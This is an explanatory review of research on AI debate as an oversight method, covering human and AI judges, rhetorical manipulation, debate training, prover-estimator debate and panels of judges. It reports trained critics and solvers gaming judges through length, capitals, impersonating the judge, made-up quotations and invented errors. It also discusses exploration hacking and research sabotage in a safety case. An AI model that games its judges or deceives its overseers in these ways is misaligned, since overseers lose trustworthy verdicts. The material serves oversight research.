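Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because people have strong feelings about it, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges ruled on claims such as the one that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, once before hearing from GPT-4o and again after three rounds of argument. The researchers gave GPT-4o web pages to cite, including misleading ones that supported the false side.

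| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues stress that its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). Nearly all of that difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

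Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who ignored the consultant and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the judges' average after consultancies.

The two groups of judges weren't quite comparable. All 68 people took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which may account for some of debate's advantage.

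Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o profiles of individual participants, covering their age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, and had it judge in their place. It was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters also had the profile, and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a profile, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. But its verdicts on debates matched the participants' no more often with a profile (66%) than without one (68%). GPT-4o may also have learned in training whether many of the claims were true, which would limit how far the result applies to questions that nobody has answered yet.

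The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate kept it steadier. About 80% of these claims were true, so a judge who accepted every claim would have scored about 80%.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway a judge when the facts stay the same. They used four detective puzzles with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent person, chosen because readers had often suspected them. Each side recounted the facts, made its case and then replied to the other.

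The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and replies using one of four manipulations:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that the speaker stated first
- logical fallacies
- technical or legal jargon
- unnecessary length

Half of the 64 rewritten debates helped the side accusing the culprit, and half helped the side accusing the innocent person. With the four originals, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and decided who was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

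Participants sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Using a manipulation therefore shifted participants toward that speaker's side by an average of 8.6 points, half the gap between those figures (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to show whether their true effects differed.

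The manipulations seem to have worked about equally well for truth and falsehood. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because their statistical model assumes a single shift for both, but it can be worked out from their totals. The manipulated side won about 60% of the time when it accused the real culprit, up from 51% in the original debates, and about 57% when it accused the innocent person, up from 49%. Overall accuracy was therefore about 51% with or without manipulation. Tricks like these do the most damage when the side with the weaker case uses them more, which it has more reason to do.

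Two features of the design affect how far the 8.6-point figure applies elsewhere. The researchers first tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, so the figure covers only rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. An opponent able to respond might have reduced the effect by pointing out fallacies or explaining the jargon.

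Judges in the original debates were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, which is more worrying for supporters of debate. In those debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Order also mattered in the AI debates on moral dilemmas, but the second speaker had the advantage. Across all 68 debates, accuracy ranged from 72% for the easiest story to 29% for the hardest.

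The story of a stolen diamond necklace shows how a weak argument can win. The thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, but many judges were more impressed by an innocent colonel's large pockets, which could have hidden the necklace. Of the judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 85% named the thief, compared with 25% of the rest. But in the story of a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

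Noticing the manipulation didn't make judges more accurate either. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say which side was using a trick. These judges chose that side less often than the other judges (48% compared with 63%). They were right just as often, though, because the side using the trick was telling the truth about half the time. An overseer who marks down a memo for its jargon could likewise reject a true claim.

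Even the judges of the detective puzzles who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half of the time. But in Khan and colleagues' debates, people who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time. Those people had verified quotations, whereas the detective judges had only what the debaters told them, and many readers had suspected the wrong person in their puzzles.

### What a verdict is worth

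An overseer can turn a judge's verdict into a likelihood ratio if she knows the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The hit rate is how often the judge rules that a system is flawed when it is flawed, and the false-alarm rate is how often the judge rules that a system is flawed when it is sound.

Suppose she has the judge hear debates about 100 past systems, 50 with a known serious flaw and 50 without. The judge rules against 40 of the flawed systems and 15 of the sound ones, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. A ruling against a new system has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which raises her estimate of a flaw from 10% to 23%, so the system is still probably sound. A ruling in favour has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and lowers her estimate to 3%.

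This judge was right about 75 of the 100 systems, but she couldn't have worked out how far to change her estimate from that figure alone. A harsher judge that ruled against 48 of the flawed systems and 23 of the sound ones would also have been right 75 times. That judge's ruling against a system would raise her estimate to only 19%, and its ruling in favour would lower it to 0.8%.

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.3. For debates, the ratio can be roughly estimated if the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 88% accurate, which gives a ratio of about 7, so their ruling against the system would raise the overseer's estimate from 10% to 45%. Rahman and colleagues' debate judges were 70% accurate,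 which gives a ratio of 2.3 and an estimate of 21%. A ruling from the detective-story judges would raise her estimate only to about 10.5%.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why these ratios vary so much. But verdicts were most reliable when both debaters had the evidence that settled the question, the judge could confirm it was genuine, and each side could answer the other. An overseer can arrange much of this by giving the critic the same test records as the developer, insisting on logs she can open herself, and allowing replies. She then has to measure the judge's hit and false-alarm rates on questions like the one she must decide, because a judge that does well with quotations from a story may do no better than chance on a safety case.

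The rates also depend on the advocates who argued the test cases. If the critic later gets better at making safe systems look dangerous, the judge's false-alarm rate will rise. An overseer who still uses the old ratio will then give too much weight to the judge's rulings against a system.

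## What happens when advocates are trained to win

Training advocates to win a judge's verdicts can quickly make the judge's measured hit and false-alarm rates out of date, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. For a critic, that could be finding real faults or writing in capitals. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of by being right.

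The judge described earlier ruled against 80% of flawed systems and 30% of sound ones, so a ruling against a system raised the overseer's estimate of a flaw from 10% to 23%. If the company trains its critic until this judge rules against 96% of flawed systems and 80% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio of a ruling against a system falls from 2.7 to 1.2, and the ruling should raise her estimate only to 12%. She can't tell this from the verdict, so she has to measure the judge again with the trained critic arguing the test cases.

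### A solver and a critic trained together

Developers can also use debate to train a model, and then the verdicts serve only as rewards. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. In the Google DeepMind experiment with a solver and a critic, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the judge saw the whole problem and solution.

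The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the Flash model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. In the debate runs, the Flash model learned to play both solver and critic, and the judge divided eight votes between them. In the baseline runs there was no critic, and the solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution. Another run rewarded the solver for matching the true answers, which the researchers otherwise used only to measure results.

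| What the solver was rewarded for | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge's votes after hearing a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. A developer who needs an AI judge usually has no true answers to compare with, so she can't tell when this happens and may train well past the peak.

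The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is then 0.61. If the solver learns to persuade the judge, which then accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 72% to 96% while the coefficient falls to 0.20. A developer watching only the reward would think training was going well.

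Without a critic, the solver began adding comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of solutions impersonated one or the other by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

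Debate's peak accuracy was two points higher. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch went to the solver's first answers.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

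In early runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long replies, and the critic had learned to exploit this. According to Kenton and colleagues' blog post, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. When a critic wins nearly every debate, a solver gets almost the same reward for a right solution as for a wrong one, so it has little to learn from.

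The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every attack. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. The word limits kept the judge's accuracy from collapsing, and all three gave similar results.

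The critic was still not honest. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge found persuasive, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. It used bold type and capitals and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. A limit that short also prevents the critic from fully explaining some errors. In the release example, a critic might need several pages to show how three harmless-looking settings together let a system switch off its monitoring.

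An earlier study also linked length to invented faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to criticise computer code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated the model's critiques, so they knew of at least one real fault. They were supposed to reward accurate criticism rather than victory over the code's author. The trained critic caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

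McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by sampling many critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for each extra passage criticised. When programmers edited the model's critiques, the teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. An overseer could have an engineer strike out a critic's unsupported objections before the judge reads the memo. This is less crude than cutting the memo off at 150 words, but the engineer may also strike out a true objection that is hard to follow.

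### What happened to the critic's instructions

Kenton and colleagues' two prompts for the critic differed most in what the critic had to do when it found no error. The "Honest Broker" had to confirm the solution, whereas the "Incentive-Aligned" critic had to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and critics with either prompt quibbled in the same adversarial way, because conceding lowered their reward. Only one of the four debate runs used the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, so the comparison could have missed small differences. Still, even when the critic had been told to be an honest broker, an overseer would have been wrong to treat its later objections as sincere.

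Kenton and colleagues think debate can succeed even if the critic lies. They keep only the solver's first answer once training ends, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must make the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. Such a critic may mislead the judge in a particular debate and still teach the solver to write solutions that withstand attack. But an overseer who uses the trained critic to review a release relies on the objections themselves.

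Rewards also overrode harmful instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary solver. This was a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has already learned. In runs with a weaker judge, a critic told to mislead the judge kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist throughout training, because the judge accepted the claims.

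### A reply helps when the judge is weak

To create that weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge then had to rely much more on what the debaters said. The critic took advantage by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question.

Letting the solver reply reduced the damage. The weakened judge stayed accurate for longer, and the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. In its replies, the solver also wrote in capitals and made accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had heard from both sides. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference in preliminary runs. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals between untrained debaters added almost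 nothing.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a less reassuring result. It used a Qwen model as solver and critic, and a weaker Llama model as judge, on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution in its first speech and criticized it in its last, when the solver could no longer respond.

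The solver could keep improving because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects 90% of right solutions and 97% of wrong ones, right solutions are still rewarded more often. But an overseer relying on this judge would learn very little from a rejection, since wrong solutions would be only about 1.08 times as likely to be rejected as right ones (0.97 / 0.90).

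Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and that the judge was already good at marking them. Training therefore had little room to improve either. The researchers in that experiment had also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps 550 words, to make the problems harder for it. The two experiments also differ in their models, judges, prompts and limits on critiques, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

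The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for the same effects without training anything. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model score every pair. It then simulated advocates that draw n of these at random and use the one that scores best for their side. In a pool of N solutions with no ties, if the worst has rank 1 and the best has rank N, the solution with rank k is chosen with probability

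(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ.

The top solution out of 50 therefore has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n imitates training the solver harder but takes less compute, and raising the corresponding number for critiques does the same for the critic.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the most damaging critiques, rather than using critiques without selection, made no measurable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment concludes that an ordinary prompted critic was enough for most of these questions.

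This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic. The results probably differ because Arcadia Alignment's solver could only choose among solutions that an ordinary model already writes, so it couldn't learn a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a solver rewarded for correct answers earned much less on new problems than on those it had practised. For a solver rewarded by the judge, the gap grew only slightly. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

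Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 questions, and its critics couldn't reason privately, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one. Its method couldn't have detected a small benefit from a better critic. The result gives an overseer a reason to try an ordinary critic first when the developer hasn't trained the system against her judge, but not to keep using that critic after many rounds of training.

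### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Word limits and replies don't help if the opponent can't find the error. Suppose an advocate claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both sides can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The advocate divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which would take more computing power than anyone has.

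This is an obfuscated argument. The opponent can only guess which claim is wrong, whereas in the earlier example about counting primes it could work out which half of the count was wrong. If one of the ten claims is false, the opponent picks it a tenth of the time. If the advocate then divides the chosen range into ten twice more, the opponent traces the error to its source in only one of 1,000 debates, and the advocate's false claim survives the other 999. A developer could accidentally make a similar argument by writing a safety case that rests on thousands of calculations no reviewer can repeat.

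*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the false subclaim. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives their probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Its reward grows with the size of the estimator's error, but it loses if it gets the direction wrong. The players repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can check one directly.

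With the ten ranges, the estimator can reply that exactly one claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The estimator thereby rejects the advocate's conclusion, which needs all ten to be true, without knowing which claim is false. If the prover picks a range at random and predicts that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about which claim is false.

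An honest prover knows more than the estimator. If the estimator gives 60% to a subclaim that the prover can show to be true, the prover predicts that the figure is too low and gains 0.4 if the person at the end agrees. The estimator might try to prevent this by changing its probabilities partway through, but the protocol also rewards the prover for correctly predicting inconsistencies between rounds. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so correctly predicting one inconsistency can make up for the prover's earlier losses.

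Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works on average if the person at the end judges correctly, an honest prover can answer every subclaim that its argument might lead to, and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however those errors are related. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

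Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If exactly 10 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong but the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. Now take an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. Long mathematical proofs have this structure, and so does a safety case with 50 components that must all hold.

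The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this delicate kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. That makes it less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and reserving the protocol for inherently uncertain evidence. The prover also has to keep its lists of subclaims short, because in their proof the bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per step.

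An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the coauthors found and corrected the error. The protocol has also had discouraging results in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still found misaligned incentives.

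### What a safety case built on debate would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would need to show in order to argue that a system is safe because it was trained by debate. The paper's example is an AI system that does research for its developer inside an isolated data centre. After about 12 hours, the system sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

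The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues.
- Nothing unacceptable can happen at that error rate.

The first claim fails if the system deliberately avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. It might, for instance, never use a certain counter-argument, to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second claim holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and if human judges make no large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but a judge who always prefers longer replies will teach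 the system to write longer replies.

The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. An overseer might accept ten scattered mistakes in a literature review, but a system that wanted to do harm could make all ten in the same security control. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and confine their argument to settings that could tolerate such errors. Even then, they don't think a developer could make a strong case with current techniques. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic hacked the judge unless the researchers restricted the critic, which is direct evidence that a well-played debate isn't necessarily honest.

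### Which protections survive a better advocate

Human judges can't assume they are harder to win over than AI judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved the other person's opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and had researched them in advance. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

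Of the original 56 debaters, 43 returned for coaching, in which they studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It had been averaging 294 words per reply and answering almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly 50 words and 90 seconds per reply, it tied with the coached debaters.

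The listeners heard only one side, and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy. It shows that limiting an advocate can reduce its influence without any change in the listener, but not that shorter replies would help an overseer reach the truth. Word limits and a right of reply are protections of this kind, and they can help even when the judge has weaknesses nobody has identified. The overseer can also enforce them herself, whereas training that rewards something else may teach an advocate to ignore an instruction to be honest.

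Other protections depend on the judge. A reply is useful only if the judge compares it with the objection, and a true objection helps only if the judge can recognise it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic directly for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for this to help. A developer in that position would gain more from improving the judge than the critic.

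An overseer can find out which kind of protection she is relying on by giving the judge the same known cases with critiques of 50, 150 and 1,000 words. If the hit rate rises with length and the false-alarm rate doesn't, the judge is using the extra detail and she can relax the limit. If both rise, the judge is probably being swayed by length itself, and she should keep the limit until she has a judge that isn't. She could also add judges with different weaknesses, a remedy for judge hacking that theorists proposed and Carro and colleagues later tested.

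## Whether a panel of judges corrects the errors of one

Adding judges helps an overseer only if they don't all make the same mistake. Judges who read the same debate see the same evidence, so a second judge helps only by interpreting it differently. When forecasters have separate evidence, it makes sense to extremise their average forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Doing the same with the judges' average would make the panel overconfident.

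### What independent votes are worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a majority vote changes accuracy when judges err independently. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of seven is right about 87% of the time. When each judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

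In the release example, one judge's ruling against the system raised the overseer's estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to 23%. If seven judges had that judge's hit and false-alarm rates and erred independently, a majority ruling against the system would raise the probability to 46%. If the seven always voted alike, their ruling would raise it only to 23%, the same as one judge's.

Real panels fall between these extremes. The table shows how often a majority is right when each judge is right 70% of the time, for different correlations between their errors. It assumes that some debates are harder than others for every judge.

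| Correlation between errors | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Judges who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because they all hear the same misleading argument. Suppose the side defending the wrong answer finds such an argument in a quarter of debates. Each judge is right 10% of the time in those debates and 90% of the time in the rest, which is 70% overall. A majority of three is then right 73.6% of the time, and a majority of seven 74.9%. Adding more judges can't raise this above 75%, because in the debates with the misleading argument, extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

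Unanimity is misleading for the same reason. When seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, but the seven in this example would be right only 75% of the time. Torun Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts that a powerful outsider may have captured, and finds that the best defence against forced agreement is a rule against convicting on a consensus. An overseer doesn't need to adopt that rule, but she should ask whether the judges on a unanimous panel reached their verdict for separate reasons or for the same one.

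### People who judged the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested single judges and panels in their October 2026 experiment with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements on ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic also had a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with the wrong general belief. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. The judges were 507 people recruited online and several AI models, which together gave more than 75,000 verdicts. Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the arguments.

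| How people judged | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of three, after debate | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence, after debate | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Individually, after debate and group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |

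Of the people who judged a debate alone, 20.7% switched to the right answer and 4.3% switched away from it. In consultancy, 20.0% switched to the right answer and 22.5% switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, which could be due to chance.

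Most of the gain in the two voting results came from the debates. The before-and-after figures compare a panel that had not read a debate with the same panel once it had. To measure what voting added, an overseer should compare the panel with a single judge who has also read the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the panels' members, people were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. Compared with a single judge after the debate, simple voting therefore added roughly 4 points and voting weighted by confidence roughly 7, a difference of two panels out of 72. With 72 panels, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so these results don't establish that three people judge better than one.

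Carro and colleagues formed these panels afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate and counting their answers, so the members never met. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in online chat rooms with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance.

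Discussion helped groups choose a job candidate in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, where members could tell each other facts the others had not seen. These judges had all read the same debate, so they had little to share except their opinions of it.

### Panels of AI judges

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

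The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, which left little for one to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested judges instructed to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about the topic. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% with debate. Claude's accuracy hardly changed overall, because debate tended to push each Claude judge further towards the belief it had been given.

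The AI panels consisted of these instructed judges. In half of the panels of three, two judges started with the right belief and one with the wrong belief, and in the other half this was reversed. When three copies of Claude voted after a debate, the panel was right 53.8% of the time, or 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Neither result was significantly better than the panel's votes before the debate. The simple vote was right 95.5% of the time when most of the judges had started with the right belief, but only 12.1% of the time when most had started with the wrong one, so voting rarely corrected an error shared by the majority. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

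Requiring the judges to agree gave worse results. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which may explain much of that drop. An overseer who had deadlocked cases reviewed again might lose less accuracy.

The judges also conformed to the majority. In panels of three Claude copies, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

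An overseer could accept conformity if the dissenters who gave in were usually the mistaken ones. In these panels, a lone judge given the right belief abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge given the wrong belief corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven copies showed a similar pattern. However, the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, so the evidence that wrong answers spread more easily than right ones is weaker than the evidence for conformity.

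In panels that mixed five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, dissenters who had been given the wrong belief corrected themselves 27.8% of the time, while those given the right belief gave way 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the mixed panels had been right 61.3% of the time before reading the debate, so the debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

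Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. The mixed panels combined different models and also gave each judge an invented identity, with attributes such as religion and political party, so it is unclear whether the models or the identities helped. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, which might have worked as well as discussion at lower cost. They also told judges to argue from an assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the changes in belief may show how a model balances two instructions, not how it weighs an argument.

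### How alike AI judges' mistakes are

When one model judges the same question several times, its errors are hardly independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by sampling one model repeatedly and estimated how strongly the votes' errors were correlated. On 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

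Condorcet's formula typically missed these juries' accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on the tricky comparisons and 9.3 on another set. When Yang and colleagues corrected the forecast for the measured correlation, the typical errors fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. With independent judges that weak, accuracy would have dropped to about 44% with three votes, because majority voting makes independent judges less accurate when each is right less than half the time. Correlation prevented that drop here. Juries of different models were also less accurate than independence would predict.

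Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. They then tested all ten possible three-judge juries from the top five judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points for three times as many judgments. These judges could see the correct answer while marking, so their task was easier than an overseer's.

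The formula they use to explain the result shows how little a large panel can add. If each of K judges errs with probability ε and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

By this measure, K judges with a correlation of ρ are worth K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.7, seven are worth about 1.35, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.43, because the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ.

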